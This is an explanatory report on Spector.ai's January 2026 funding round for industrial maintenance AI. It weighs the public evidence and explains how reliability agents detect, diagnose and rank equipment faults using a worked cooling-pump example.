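# Spector.ai's INR 58 crore funding round and the evidence for industrial AI agents

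## The funding round and the maintenance problem behind it

Spector.ai is a young company that sells AI software for maintaining industrial equipment. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised INR 58 crore, about $6.7 million (Entrepreneur India, *Spector.ai Raises INR 58 Cr Funding Led by IvyCap Ventures*, 8 January 2026). The venture-capital firm IvyCap Ventures led the round, and US-based strategic investors joined. The company is headquartered in the US, does much of its engineering in India, and sells to oil and gas, chemicals, manufacturing, utilities and automotive firms. According to a company statement in DealStreetAsia's *India Digest*, it will use the money to speed up product development, expand installations at large customers worldwide, and improve its underlying AI, its agents and its knowledge graph, which is a database of equipment, sensors, faults and repairs and the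 relations between them.

A crore is ten million, so INR 58 crore is 580 million rupees. The lead investor in a round negotiates the terms and usually puts in the largest share of the money. A strategic investor is typically an operating company that buys a stake partly for business reasons, such as early access to a technology it may use. BrightAI, which uses AI sensors, robots and drones to watch pipes and power lines, had both kinds of investor in a much larger round in a neighbouring field. *BrightAI raises $97M to put AI sensors and robots on pipes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company raised $97 million in November 2026. Smith Point Capital led the round, and the energy-equipment company GE Vernova joined as both investor and customer, according to EconoTimes' *BrightAI Secures $97 Million to Expand Industrial Monitoring Globally* (2026). An investor that also uses the product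 has seen it in operation, but it also has a reason to praise it.

### The plant and its people

In a plant, an asset is a piece of equipment such as a pump, compressor or turbine. Refineries, chemical works and power stations are asset-intensive, meaning they have invested heavily in such equipment and earn money only while it runs. If one compressor stops, it can cut off the supply to everything downstream. Unplanned downtime is time lost to production stops that nobody scheduled.

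Operators run the process, from a control room and on foot, and are usually the first to see an alarm. Reliability engineers study why equipment fails and decide what maintenance each machine should get. Maintenance planners turn those decisions and the day's breakdowns into work orders, which list the job, the machine and the parts for the crew. They then look for a gap in production when the crew can do the work.

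Without a system of priorities, staff spend almost all their time on urgent jobs, whether or not they are important, according to *Best Practices for Equipment O&M*, a guide to operations and maintenance from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The US Department of Energy (2014) describes the same problem with pumps. A crew can be so busy replacing seals and bearings that it overlooks the system around the pump, which may be causing the repeated wear.

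### Three ways to look after a pump

In a pump that pushes cooling water through a chemical plant, an electric motor turns a shaft, bearings hold the shaft in place, and a seal limits how much water leaks out along the shaft. Bearings wear, and a badly worn one eventually seizes.

Under reactive maintenance, the plant runs the pump until it fails. This costs nothing beforehand, but when the bearing fails it may damage the seal and shaft too, and the plant pays overtime and hunts for parts while production is stopped. Thomas and Weiss (2020), in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe this as the strategy with the lowest initial cost and often the highest long-run cost. They make an exception for light bulbs. When one burns out, the others still give light, nothing else is damaged, and anyone can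 replace it. A small pump with an identical spare piped in beside it is a fairly similar case, so running it to failure may be sensible.

Preventive maintenance follows a calendar or a count of running hours. The crew lubricates the bearings, checks that the motor and pump shafts line up and inspects the seal, whether or not anything looks wrong. PNNL estimates that this saves an average of 12% to 18% compared with a purely reactive programme, but warns that catastrophic failures remain likely and that crews will do unnecessary work, sometimes damaging a healthy machine.

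Fixed maintenance schedules are a problem partly because of how failure rates change with age. PNNL describes a "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common soon after installation because of poor design or fitting, then occur at a nearly constant rate for a long time, then rise steeply as parts wear out. A scheduled replacement helps if it comes just before the steep rise. If it comes during the long flat period, the crew replaces a sound bearing with a new one that still has to get through the early period of frequent failures.

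Predictive maintenance schedules repairs based on measurements instead of the calendar. A sensor on the pump records vibration, and when its strength or frequency drifts from the usual pattern, the crew schedules a bearing replacement before the bearing seizes. The trend is more useful than any single reading, according to the US Industrial Technologies Program's *Maintain Pumping Systems Effectively* (2005). The tip sheet also covers measuring the motor's current, which can reveal failing insulation or a damaged rotor, and checking the lubricating oil for metal particles, which point to bearing trouble. Oil analysis is expensive, however, and suits only large, oil-lubricated pumps.

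Before predictive maintenance can save a plant money, the plant has to buy sensors and software, train people, and work out which measurements should trigger a repair. PNNL holds that a well-run predictive programme will nearly eliminate catastrophic failures. Thomas and Weiss say only that it likely brings the least downtime. Their caution seems the better guide, since they found that much of the economic evidence consisted of individual case studies and anecdotes.

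Most plants mix reactive, preventive and predictive maintenance. NIST's *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance* reports survey averages of 45.7% reactive, 31.8% preventive and 17.3% predictive. The survey drew only 85 responses, some of them unusable, so these shares are a rough guide to factories. They are a poor guide to refineries because no responses came from makers of petroleum or chemical products, two of the industries that Spector.ai wants to serve.

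### Availability

Engineers commonly sum up how dependable a machine is by its availability, the probability that it is in working order at a given moment. NCHRP, a US highway research programme, gives the usual formula:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, here the average number of hours the pump runs before it breaks down, and MTTR is the mean time to repair it. A pump that runs for 950 hours between failures and takes 50 hours to repair has an availability of 950 / (950 + 50), or 95%. If the plant needs the pump all year, it is out of action for 438 of the year's 8,760 hours.

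Availability depends only on the ratio of the time between failures to the repair time. Halving the repair time to 25 hours raises availability to 97.4%, as does doubling the time between failures to 1,900 hours while repairs still take 50. Monitoring software can therefore help by preventing failures or by speeding up diagnosis after one. Availability doesn't show how often a machine fails, however. A pump that fails every 95 hours and takes five hours to fix is also 95% available, but a maintenance crew wouldn't want one that fails so often.

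In *Availability*, a NASA note on definitions, Adams calls availability calculated from MTBF and MTTR "inherent" availability. It leaves out scheduled maintenance, the wait for parts and administrative delay, all of which "operational" availability includes. Suppose the plant does no scheduled work on the pump, and each repair waits 100 hours for a bearing. Inherent availability is still 95%, but operational availability is 950 / (950 + 50 + 100), or 86.4%.

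When a vendor promises less downtime, a buyer needs to know whether the figure refers to unplanned downtime or total downtime. If an early warning turns a 50-hour breakdown into a 20-hour planned stop, unplanned downtime from that fault falls by 100%, but total downtime from it falls by 60%.

A plant's availability also depends on whether its pumps have standbys. If two pumps fail independently and each works 95% of the time, both are working 90.25% of the time, and at least one is working 99.75% of the time. A warning about a pump therefore mostly saves repair costs if the pump has a standby, but may save a day's production if it doesn't.

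### From alarm to advice

Getting from an odd vibration reading to a repaired pump involves several distinct jobs. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), an international standard on predicting machine faults, lists detection, diagnosis, prognosis, recommending actions and, finally, a post-mortem.

Detecting an anomaly means noticing that the pump has departed from normal, for example that its vibration has risen by half since last week. Diagnosis means finding out why. Rising vibration can come from a failing bearing, erosion of the impeller (the spinning wheel that moves the water), or a problem in the coupling between motor and pump, and each needs a different repair. Engineers call each way a part can fail a "failure mode". Root-cause analysis works back from the symptom or failure to what produced it. If the bearing wore out because the shafts were misaligned,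 a new bearing will wear out too unless somebody aligns them.

Prediction means estimating when the failure will happen. According to the ISO standard, "there can be no exactitude in the process", because the timing depends on both the machine's present condition and how hard the plant will run it in the coming weeks. A useful prediction therefore gives a probability over a period, such as a 70% chance that the bearing will fail within a month.

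Prescribing an action means deciding what to do about the fault and when. For example, a plant might order a bearing today, run the pump more gently until Thursday and replace the part during that day's cleaning stop. Much of the information needed for that decision is unrelated to vibration, such as whether the storeroom has a spare, who is on shift and what an hour of lost production costs.

Mistakes in one step carry forward to the next. If software got each of the four steps right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time. So a good detection score is weak evidence that the software gives good advice. The ambition to automate the whole chain dates back to at least 2007. That year, ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* set out an architecture for monitoring software with separate blocks for detecting a changed state, assessing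 health, forecasting and generating advice. It explicitly did not address how errors spread between the blocks.

### What an agent adds

Much of the older software apparently did little more than raise an alarm when a reading crossed a limit set by an engineer. The chief executive of UptimeAI, a rival of Spector.ai, says that most tools of the past decade reported that something was wrong and left scarce experts to check the alarm, find the cause and choose the remedy. He has a product to sell, but the 2007 standard gives an independent reason to believe some of this. Monitoring systems of that time could not easily exchange data without a large integration effort, so engineers had to combine the data themselves. Inc42's *Spector.ai Raises $6.7 Mn To Scale Its Industrial AI Offerings* describes the problem that Spector.ai addresses in similar terms, citing scattered data, manual inspections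 and rule-based systems that miss early signs of failure.

An industrial AI agent is software that uses an AI model, often a large language model like those behind chatbots, to choose and carry out steps toward a task in an industrial plant. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026), whose case study is chiller maintenance, builds on a loop of thought, action and observation. The model identifies the information it needs, runs a query or code, reads the result and chooses the next step.

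For the cooling-water pump, an agent might fetch three months of vibration readings, look up which failure modes fit them, find in old work orders that a crew changed the bearing last spring, extend the trend with a forecasting model, and draft a work order for a planner to approve. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a set of test tasks for maintenance agents, includes tools for sensor history, failure modes, forecasts and work-order records. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) also lists coordinating spare parts, answering technicians' questions from manuals, and sending robots to read gauges and look for leaks.

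With older software, an engineer either wrote a rule in advance that set the sequence of steps or carried out the steps by hand after the alarm. An agent can choose the sequence itself to suit the case. It can also use written material, such as manuals and past work orders, which a threshold on a vibration sensor does not use.

An agent's mistaken diagnosis can also be more persuasive than a false alarm from a fixed limit, because it comes with reasons. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that a wrong answer linking a sensor to a fault could mislead maintenance staff or operators. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) traces some errors to using language models to count and join records, which a database query does the same way every time, and proposes using a knowledge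 graph for that work instead.

Spector.ai says it does something similar. Inc42 reports that the company's agents combine live data from several sources into an "Asset Health Knowledge Graph". F4 Fund's *Spector*, a short profile on an investor's site, says they extract plant data to train models, identify failure modes, and help operators with diagnosis, root causes and recommended actions. The pitch is not unusual. In Melamed's *IBM introduces Maximo Condition Insight*, an IBM vice president likewise describes AI as having moved beyond prediction to "explanation and automation". Results from other vendors' systems and from research prototypes are therefore relevant to whether a product like Spector.ai's can work, but they cannot establish that this one does.

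Public statements and press reports about the round can establish who invested and what the company promises, but an investment doesn't test the product. Surveys of plants can show how much downtime costs and whether a promised saving is arithmetically possible. They can't easily isolate the effect of monitoring, because plants that monitor their machines closely may also be better run in other ways. In controlled tests, researchers run software on faults whose causes they already know, so they can measure its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and its recall (the share of real faults that raise an alarm). The test data is usually tidier than what a plant produces. Reports from working plants can show whether anyone acted on the software's advice and what happened next, but the vendor or its customer often writes them without comparing the plant to a similar one that doesn't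 use the software.

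## What the public record says about the deal

Nearly everything published about Spector.ai's funding comes from one statement the company issued in early January 2026. DealStreetAsia credits that statement when it describes how the company will spend the money. Other outlets gave much the same account without crediting it. Vardhan, in *Industrial AI startup Spector.ai raises Rs 58 Cr led by IvyCap Ventures*, lists the planned uses in the same order and in almost the same words. Both Vardhan and Entrepreneur India then say the agents are meant to prevent failures, improve uptime, optimise throughput and energy efficiency, and cut the lifetime cost of equipment. Two reporters working separately would be unlikely to pick the same benefits in the same order. PropTechBuzz's *Spector.ai Raises INR 58 Cr (about USD 6.7 Million) Funding* (2026), which appeared five days after the first reports,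 repeats the list.

Some records repeat other outlets' reporting. Venture Intelligence's *Industrial AI startup Spector.ai raises $6.7 M from IvyCap Ventures* credits the news site Tech in Asia. Simplify's *Spector.ai*, a profile on a jobs site, carries short summaries of stories from Tech in Asia and The Economic Times. The figure of INR 58 crore appears in seven places, but none of the January news stories cites a company filing or quotes anyone at IvyCap, so the repetition doesn't show that the figure was independently checked.

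The figure is still probably right, because Spector.ai knows how much it raised. The company's statement is also decent evidence that IvyCap led the round, since IvyCap would presumably have objected if it had been wrongly named. The statement is much weaker evidence of how well the software works, because the company has an obvious interest in promoting it and a reporter on a daily deadline has little means of checking.

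### The founders and where the company sits

Inc42 added the most to the common text, including details of the founders' careers. Prashant Nedungadi, the chief executive, was a vice-president at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and hosting. Before that he co-founded two e-commerce ventures, NimbleCommerce and Andale. Inc42 describes his co-founder, Sukrit Goel, as chief executive of another company, InteligenAI, but does not say whether he still runs it.

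Nedungadi has started companies before, and both men have worked in software, but Inc42 doesn't mention either of them working in a refinery or chemical plant. That may not be a serious gap, since a founder can hire reliability engineers or learn from a customer's engineers. But the company's pitch rests partly on "industrial domain knowledge", and the January reports don't name anyone who supplies it.

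Sources disagree about when the two men founded the company. Inc42 gives 2024, while Venture Intelligence gives 2023, as do Simplify, Preqin's *Spector.ai*, a profile in a database of private investments, and Built In's *Spector.AI*, a page on a technology jobs site. Databases like these often copy one another, so the four that give 2023 may well not be independent. Both years may also be right, if the founders began work in 2023 and registered the company the next year. Either way, Spector.ai was at most about three years old when it announced the round, so it can't have a long record of monitoring machines from installation to wear-out.

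The disagreement over where the company is based is easier to resolve. Entrepreneur India calls it "Bengaluru-based" but also says its headquarters are in the US, as does Vardhan. Preqin lists San Jose, California, in the location field and Bangalore, the older name for Bengaluru, in the text beneath. Venture Intelligence names both cities. These accounts are consistent with a head office in San Jose and many engineers in Bengaluru, where Built In shows the company advertising for a machine-learning engineer. Gleanmark's *SPECTOR AI Trademark* lists "Spector.AI, Inc." as the applicant for a US trademark in March 2026, which also suggests an American parent company. Indian outlets nonetheless count the round as Indian startup funding, and this affects which other rounds it is compared with.

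### IvyCap and its link to the chief executive

IvyCap Ventures is an Indian venture-capital firm that finds many of its deals and advisers through the alumni networks of the country's engineering and business schools. Its team page, *The Driving Forces*, describes a $600 million firm that backs more than 50 companies. A 2024 version gave $530 million and more than 30 companies in the founder's biography, but $250 million in an adviser's, presumably an outdated figure.

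The companies that IvyCap presents as its best known include a jeweller, a beauty retailer, a biryani chain and a satellite maker. It doesn't list industrial maintenance among its fields, though "DeepTech", its label for companies built on hard engineering or science, could cover it. At least one partner, according to IvyCap, developed products early in his career for General Electric and for Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. So the firm had someone who could ask sensible technical questions, although the public record doesn't show who examined Spector.ai or how.

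Inc42 also reports that Nedungadi has been associated with IvyCap "as a board member since 2015". No other account of the round mentions this, and Inc42 doesn't specify which board. The distinction matters because a director of a venture firm helps to oversee it and may have a say in its investments, whereas a member of an advisory board may only mentor founders and make introductions. IvyCap has bodies of both kinds. Its 2024 team page lists a chairman of the firm and an alumni trust with its own chair and board of advisers. A register of the firm's directors would settle which role Nedungadi holds, if he still holds one.

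If the report is right, IvyCap's partners had known Nedungadi for about ten years when they invested. That may have made them better judges of his ability than a new investor could be, but it may also have helped him get a quicker hearing or better terms than a stranger with the same software. Venture investors often back people they know, and nothing on record suggests that anyone acted improperly or that Nedungadi took part in IvyCap's decision. Still, the round would be better evidence of IvyCap's confidence in the founder than of how an investor with no ties to him would judge the product.

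### The investors without names

The US strategic investors could provide that outside assessment, but in its statement Spector.ai does not name them or say how many there are. An investment from a refinery operator that had tried the agents on its own compressors would be stronger evidence of the software's quality than IvyCap's, while one from a distributor hoping to resell the software would be weaker evidence. By contrast, GE Vernova is publicly known to be both an investor in BrightAI and a customer, so readers can take both roles into account.

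Preqin lists a second investor, Blume Ventures, as a participant in the January round and a current shareholder. Blume is an Indian venture-capital firm, so it doesn't match the description of a strategic investor based in the US. Perhaps Blume joined the round but was left out of the statement, or perhaps it bought its stake earlier and the database merged the two events. The entry may also be a mistake. Much of the profile is loosely worded (contracts "may include tiered pricing plans"), and Preqin invites readers of the page to send corrections. Blume's involvement is best treated as unconfirmed.

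Spector.ai may also have raised money earlier. DealStreetAsia calls this the company's "latest" round, which suggests at least one before it, while Simplify counts only one in total. The investment firm F4 Fund has a profile of Spector.ai on its website, as investors usually do for companies they partly own, but none of the January reports mentions F4. An earlier, smaller investment by F4, Blume or both would explain most of these discrepancies, but no dated announcement of one has surfaced.

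### Rupees, dollars and crores

The rupee and dollar figures for the round don't quite agree. Dividing 580 million rupees by $6.7 million gives an exchange rate of 86.6 rupees to the dollar. The same DealStreetAsia page reports a share offering by the software company Amagi Media Labs at Rs 1,788.62 crore, or $200 million, which converts at 89.4 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, Spector.ai raised about $6.5 million.

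The $200 million is a round number, so 89.4 is only a rough guide to the market exchange rate. Pratiksha (2026), in *India Rupee Review*, reported that the rupee closed at 90.0175 to the dollar on 8 January, the day the first stories appeared. It traded between 89.73 and 90.13 that day, so INR 58 crore was worth $6.44 million to $6.46 million. The announcement appears to use a rate about a year old. Kotak Mutual Fund (2026) gives 86.64 for January 2025, and the Federal Reserve's *Indian Rupees to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate* gives an average of 87.15 for 2025.

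| Date of the rate | Rupees per dollar | INR 58 crore in dollars | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 86.64 | $6.69 million | Kotak Mutual Fund |
| Average for 2025 | 87.15 | $6.66 million | Federal Reserve |
| 8 January 2026, close | 90.02 | $6.44 million | Pratiksha |
| 30 January 2026 | 91.90 | $6.31 million | Kotak Mutual Fund |

Rounding can't account for the difference. If the true sum were as high as INR 58.5 crore and the dollar figure as low as $6.65 million, the implied rate would still be only INR 88.0 to the dollar. The investors may have agreed the deal some time in 2025, in dollars or at that day's rate, and Spector.ai announced it months later. Or whoever wrote the statement may have used an old rate. If the investors paid in dollars, $6.7 million is the real figure, and the rupee equivalent on 8 January was about INR 60.3 crore. The discrepancy of roughly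 $260,000, or 4%, is too small to change anyone's view of the company, but it is one more sign that the outlets passed on the figures as they received them.

Some automated pages have much larger errors. SignalBase, a site that sells leads to salespeople, has published at least six notices of Spector.ai raising money, each with a different amount. One has the correct figure of $6.7 million. *Spector.AI Closes $58M Seed* reports about nine times that, apparently because software kept the number 58 but misread "crore" as "million" and rupees as dollars. *Spector.AI Raises $5.8B* seems to repeat that mistake and also misplace the decimal point by two places, giving a sum about sixty times BrightAI's round.

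The other three amounts, $8.6 million, $1.5 million and $900,000, have no obvious origin. Each comes from a separate SignalBase notice, the last titled *Spector.AI Raises $900K Seed*. The two smaller sums could be traces of the earlier investment that DealStreetAsia's wording hints at, but they are poor evidence for it because they appear among notices with such unreliable amounts. All six notices describe the product in nearly identical terms, so someone who found only the $58 million page would see no reason in the text to doubt it.

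### How big the round is

This was an ordinary deal for IvyCap. Its third fund closed at INR 2,100 crore and planned first investments averaging INR 30 crore to INR 50 crore in roughly 25 companies, according to Entrepreneur's *IvyCap Ventures*. Spector.ai's entire round equals 2.8% of that fund. If IvyCap invested its usual amount, it supplied between 52% and 86% of the round, and other investors supplied the remaining INR 8 crore to INR 28 crore. This is an estimate, and the January reports don't say which IvyCap fund invested.

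Under the same plan, 25 first investments at those averages would use INR 750 crore to INR 1,250 crore, much less than the whole fund. After fees, venture funds normally hold back some money to increase their stakes in the companies that do well. If Spector.ai's money came from this fund, IvyCap can probably afford to invest more. Whether it does will be more informative than the first cheque, because by then it will have seen the company's accounts and heard from its customers.

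StartupTalky's *Daily Indian Startup Funding Roundup* (2026) lists eight companies for 8 January. Spector.ai's round is the largest with a stated amount, ahead of $5 million for Nitro Commerce, which sells AI tools to online shops, and $4.6 million for Aivar, an AI services firm. According to Inc42, India's AI startups have raised just over $1.8 billion in the past decade, so Spector.ai's round is less than 0.5% of that total.

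Spector.ai's round is small compared with the funding of US companies that sell AI to heavy industry. Kahn (2026), in *Arrakis, betting AI’s biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work*, reported in July that Arrakis, which had been working without publicity, had launched publicly with $38 million. That is nearly six times Spector.ai's round at the January exchange rate, and BrightAI's $97 million is fifteen times as large. Part of the difference from BrightAI comes from what each company sells. BrightAI's sensors, robots and drones are costly to develop and build, whereas Spector.ai says that its software connects to systems a plant already has, which can let it do more with less money.

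Selling to refineries is still expensive, even without hardware. To expand at large customers worldwide as planned, Spector.ai will have to send people to plants, connect to each plant's data systems, and wait while cautious buyers run trials. Simplify names C3.ai, IBM, Siemens and AspenTech as the incumbents that already take most of the spending on industrial reliability. Its profile looks machine-written and deserves little weight as analysis, but these are large suppliers of industrial software, and some already have products inside the plants Spector.ai wants to enter.

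Inc42 expects investors in Indian AI to concentrate on fewer companies, favouring those with their own intellectual property or data, and to take longer to decide on general-purpose applications built on other firms' models. Spector.ai could belong to either group. Rivals would find it hard to copy a knowledge graph filled with fault histories from many plants, but easy to copy an agent that mostly passes a customer's manuals to a commercial language model. The announcement mentions a knowledge graph but not its size or who owns the plant data in it.

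### What the company has kept to itself

Neither Spector.ai nor IvyCap has published a valuation, the price that the deal puts on the whole company. It follows from the size of the investment and the stake that the investors received:

valuation after the round = money invested / share of the company sold

We can tell little about how highly investors value a company from the size of a round unless we also know what share they received. If the investors got 20% of Spector.ai for their INR 58 crore, the company was worth INR 290 crore after the deal, or about $32 million at the January rate. If they got 10%, it was worth twice that.

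The January reports also don't give Spector.ai's revenue, profit or loss, or the number of plants using its software, and they name no customers. Preqin describes large industrial clients on three continents who typically pay by annual subscription, but it doesn't name them or give figures. The public record doesn't show how the investors divided the round, whether any of them took a board seat, or whether Spector.ai has received all the money. Investors sometimes pay in instalments that depend on the company meeting targets, so a company can announce more than it has received.

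Private companies usually keep most of these details quiet, and a plant owner may not want others to know which of its compressors have problems. Still, the missing customer names matter more than the missing valuation, because a named refinery could confirm that it uses the agents and describe what happened when it followed their advice. For now, anyone judging the product has only the seller's description.

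Built In listed Spector.ai as having 18 employees in June 2026, and Simplify listed it as having 11 to 50 in August. Simplify also shows headcount growth of exactly 0% over six months, one year and two years. For a company founded in 2023 or 2024, that almost certainly reflects missing data rather than a measurement.

Eighteen people can build a serious product, but they can't support many refineries at once if each one needs its own connections and tuned models. If each employee cost $150,000 a year including overheads, a guess between Californian and Indian pay, the wage bill would be $2.7 million a year, and the $6.44 million raised would cover it for about two years and five months. Hiring would shorten that, and the company evidently planned to hire, since Simplify listed six open jobs in August.

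Spector.ai appears to have announced nothing further about its funding or customers by early December 2026. In August, the newest items in Simplify's news list for the company were still the January stories. The only other item was about the sale of an unrelated Dublin IT firm also called Spector.

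## How industrial reliability agents work

According to Inc42, Spector.ai's agents draw on its "Asset Health Knowledge Graph", analyse images and time series (dated readings such as vibration or temperature), and make recommendations in real time. F4 Fund adds that the agents help set up the system at a new plant, where the data they extract is used for supervised training. In this kind of training, a model learns from past cases labelled with the right answer.

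The company's trademark filings contain the longest list of functions. Gleanmark's *Spector.AI, Inc* shows six pending US applications, all dated 6 March 2026. They cover the names SPECTOR AI, AGENT TWIN and AGENTIC TWIN, each once as downloadable software and once as an online service. The wording is the same for all three names, so the filings aren't evidence of three different products. The functions include collecting data, detecting anomalies, finding root causes, predicting failures, tuning performance, and generating "alerts, diagnostics, reports, recommendations, and corrective actions". The online service also includes technical consulting. A firm can apply for a trademark on something it only intends to sell, and lawyers tend to draft such lists broadly, so the list is better evidence of the company's ambitions than of working features.

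Spector.ai has not published its internal design, so this section relies on systems whose makers have described them, especially IBM's Maximo Condition Insight. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026), O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM Research, describe what is evidently the agent behind that product. Spector.ai's software may differ from IBM's at any step.

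The cooling-water pump in a chemical plant can serve as the running example. All the figures for it are invented.

### Gathering readings and records

On Monday morning, a sensor on the pump's bearing housing measures a vibration of 4.6 millimetres per second. The plant stores these readings in a database, its work orders in a maintenance-management system, and its manuals as ordinary documents. An agent needs all three sources, and it must identify "P-101", "CW pump A" and "cooling pump north" as the same machine.

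This matching is hard because, as O'Donncha and colleagues found, sensor names are inconsistent across systems, and the links between a sensor and a particular machine are often partial or ambiguous. Melamed, announcing the IBM product, promises summaries "without data modeling, integration or technical set up". That may be true for a customer whose records are already tidy, but the research paper gives a buyer a better idea of the work involved. When the researchers ran the system on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites, it classified a substantial share of them as "Not Enough Data". This is better than a confident guess, but the plant learns little about those machines.

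The sensor may be faulty. If its mounting has worked loose, it may report 4.6 from a pump that is running well, and every later step will rely on that reading. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in Australia and five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and against what they can see and hear. For the pump, a technician with a handheld vibration meter could check the reading in minutes.

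### Deciding what is normal

A reading of 4.6 means little without an expected value. Suppose that over the past year, at its present speed and flow, the healthy pump averaged 2.8 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard deviation measures how widely readings usually scatter around their average. The software can then score the new reading:

z = (reading − expected value) / standard deviation = (4.6 − 2.8) / 0.4 = 4.5

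The reading is 4.5 standard deviations above average. It triggers an alarm if the plant's limit is lower than that. If healthy readings followed a bell curve, 0.27% of them would fall more than three standard deviations from the average. A plant that reads 1,000 sensors every hour collects 24,000 readings a day, so a limit of three would produce about 65 false alarms daily. If the plant has one real fault a week, staff would have to check about 450 false alarms for each real one. With a limit of 4.5, a false alarm would come about once every six days, but the software would miss faults that cause smaller deviations. Real readings also fall far from the average more often than a bell curve predicts, so the true number of false alarms would probably be higher at either limit.

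CISA and its partners advise operators to find out how many false alarms a system raises compared with the number of real faults. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

O'Donncha and colleagues use the same score for gauges such as temperature and pressure. For meters that only count upwards, such as running hours, their software measures the increase from one reading to the next. It flags a reset to a lower value, an unusually fast or slow rise, and a long flat stretch. The language model receives only summaries of these events, not the raw readings. This keeps the arithmetic out of the language model but limits what the system can detect. Vibration specialists diagnose bearing faults largely from vibration frequencies, and a daily average discards that information.

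Another weakness of the published formula is that it calculates the average and standard deviation from the whole series, including the unusual reading, so an extreme value increases the standard deviation used to judge it. With N readings, no single one can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the average. For ten readings the maximum is 2.85, so a limit of three standard deviations would never trigger an alarm, however hard the pump shook. A score of 4.5 would need at least 23 readings. O'Donncha and colleagues don't give their limit, but they also look for abrupt jumps, which may catch such cases. Calculating the average from earlier, healthy readings, as in the pump example, avoids this problem.

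The expected value can also be out of date. If operators sped up the pump last week and it normally vibrates at 4.2 mm/s at the new speed, the reading of 4.6 is only one standard deviation high and probably harmless. A model that accounts for speed and flow would adjust for this, unlike a fixed average. Retraining the model every month on the latest data risks missing real faults, because if a bearing wears slowly enough, the model will treat the vibration of a worn bearing as normal.

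### From a symptom to possible faults

Once the agent has detected a change, it needs a list of possible causes. Many plants already have one from failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. Engineers go through a machine part by part and record in a table how each part can fail, what would cause the failure and what its effects would be. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes FMEA as a common source of knowledge for fault diagnosis across many industries, with standards such as IEC 60812:2018 that set out both the table and the procedure.

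In the traditional version, the engineers also give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity is how bad the consequences would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect in time. For the pump, the engineers might score bearing wear at 7 × 5 × 4 = 140, shaft misalignment at 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 and cavitation at 6 × 3 × 5 = 90. In cavitation, vapour bubbles form where the pressure in the pump is low, then collapse and pit the metal. On these scores, the plant would deal with bearing wear first. If a vibration sensor cut the detection score for bearing wear from 4 to 2, the risk number would halve to 70.

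The risk priority number can mislead because the scores multiplied to produce it are rankings, not quantities. A severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. A rare failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, the same as a frequent nuisance at 3 × 5 × 4. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the number in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives severity more weight.

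The risk number is also meant for planning which failures to guard against, not for diagnosing one that has happened. An agent that ranked the possible causes of a vibration by risk number could put a dangerous but unlikely fault above a mild but probable one. For diagnosis, the useful parts of the table are the failure modes and their symptoms and causes.

A knowledge graph can store those as links. One link records that sensor V-7 measures pump P-101. Others record that P-101 contains a bearing, that the bearing can fail by wear, that wear shows up as high-frequency vibration, and that the remedy is a new bearing with a certain part number. The software follows the links from the alarm to every failure mode that could produce the symptom, then from each failure mode to its remedy. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews efforts to extend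 FMEA with AI and ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for describing things and their relations. Spector.ai's graph presumably holds links like these. Leonida reports in *AI Agents Bring Unified Context to Manufacturing Operations* that another industrial AI company, Augury, has also built agents on such a graph, an "Industrial Context Graph" that draws on its own machine-health data.

Past repairs are harder to attach to the graph, because technicians describe them in their own words. "Brg noisy, swapped" and "replaced DE bearing, rough" may refer to the same fault. O'Donncha and colleagues convert each work order and each failure mechanism into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then look for the set of matches, T, that minimises

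C·T − εH(T) + ρ₁KL(T1, w) + ρ₂KL(Tᵀ1, m)

The first term is the total distance in meaning between matched texts. The second rewards spreading a match over several plausible mechanisms. The last two penalize leaving work orders (w) or mechanisms (m) unmatched but don't forbid it, so a work order about repainting the pump's casing doesn't have to match any failure.

A wrong link can ruin an otherwise sound diagnosis. If the graph assigns V-7 to the standby pump, the agent may correctly recognise a worn bearing but send the crew to open a healthy machine. A chain of links can also stop too early. The *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation* paper notes that FMEA is meant to cover many failures, not to trace long chains of causes, and it cites a 2023 evaluation in which causes inferred from FMEA were less detailed than those experts listed. For the pump, the table may stop at "bearing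 wear" when misaligned shafts caused the wear.

### Ranking the causes

Suppose the graph lists three possible faults: bearing wear, misalignment and cavitation. A standard way to rank them is Bayes' rule, which combines each fault's prior, its probability before considering the new evidence, with its likelihood, the probability of seeing the symptom if the pump has that fault. If five of the last ten faults on such pumps were worn bearings, three were misalignments and two were cavitation, the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Here the symptom is a sharp rise in high-frequency vibration, which occurs in 70% of bearing wear cases, 20% of misalignments and 10% of cavitation cases.

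The software multiplies the two numbers for each fault, then divides by the total of 0.43 so that the results add up to 100%.

| Fault | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wear | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 81% |
| Misalignment | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 14% |
| Cavitation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |

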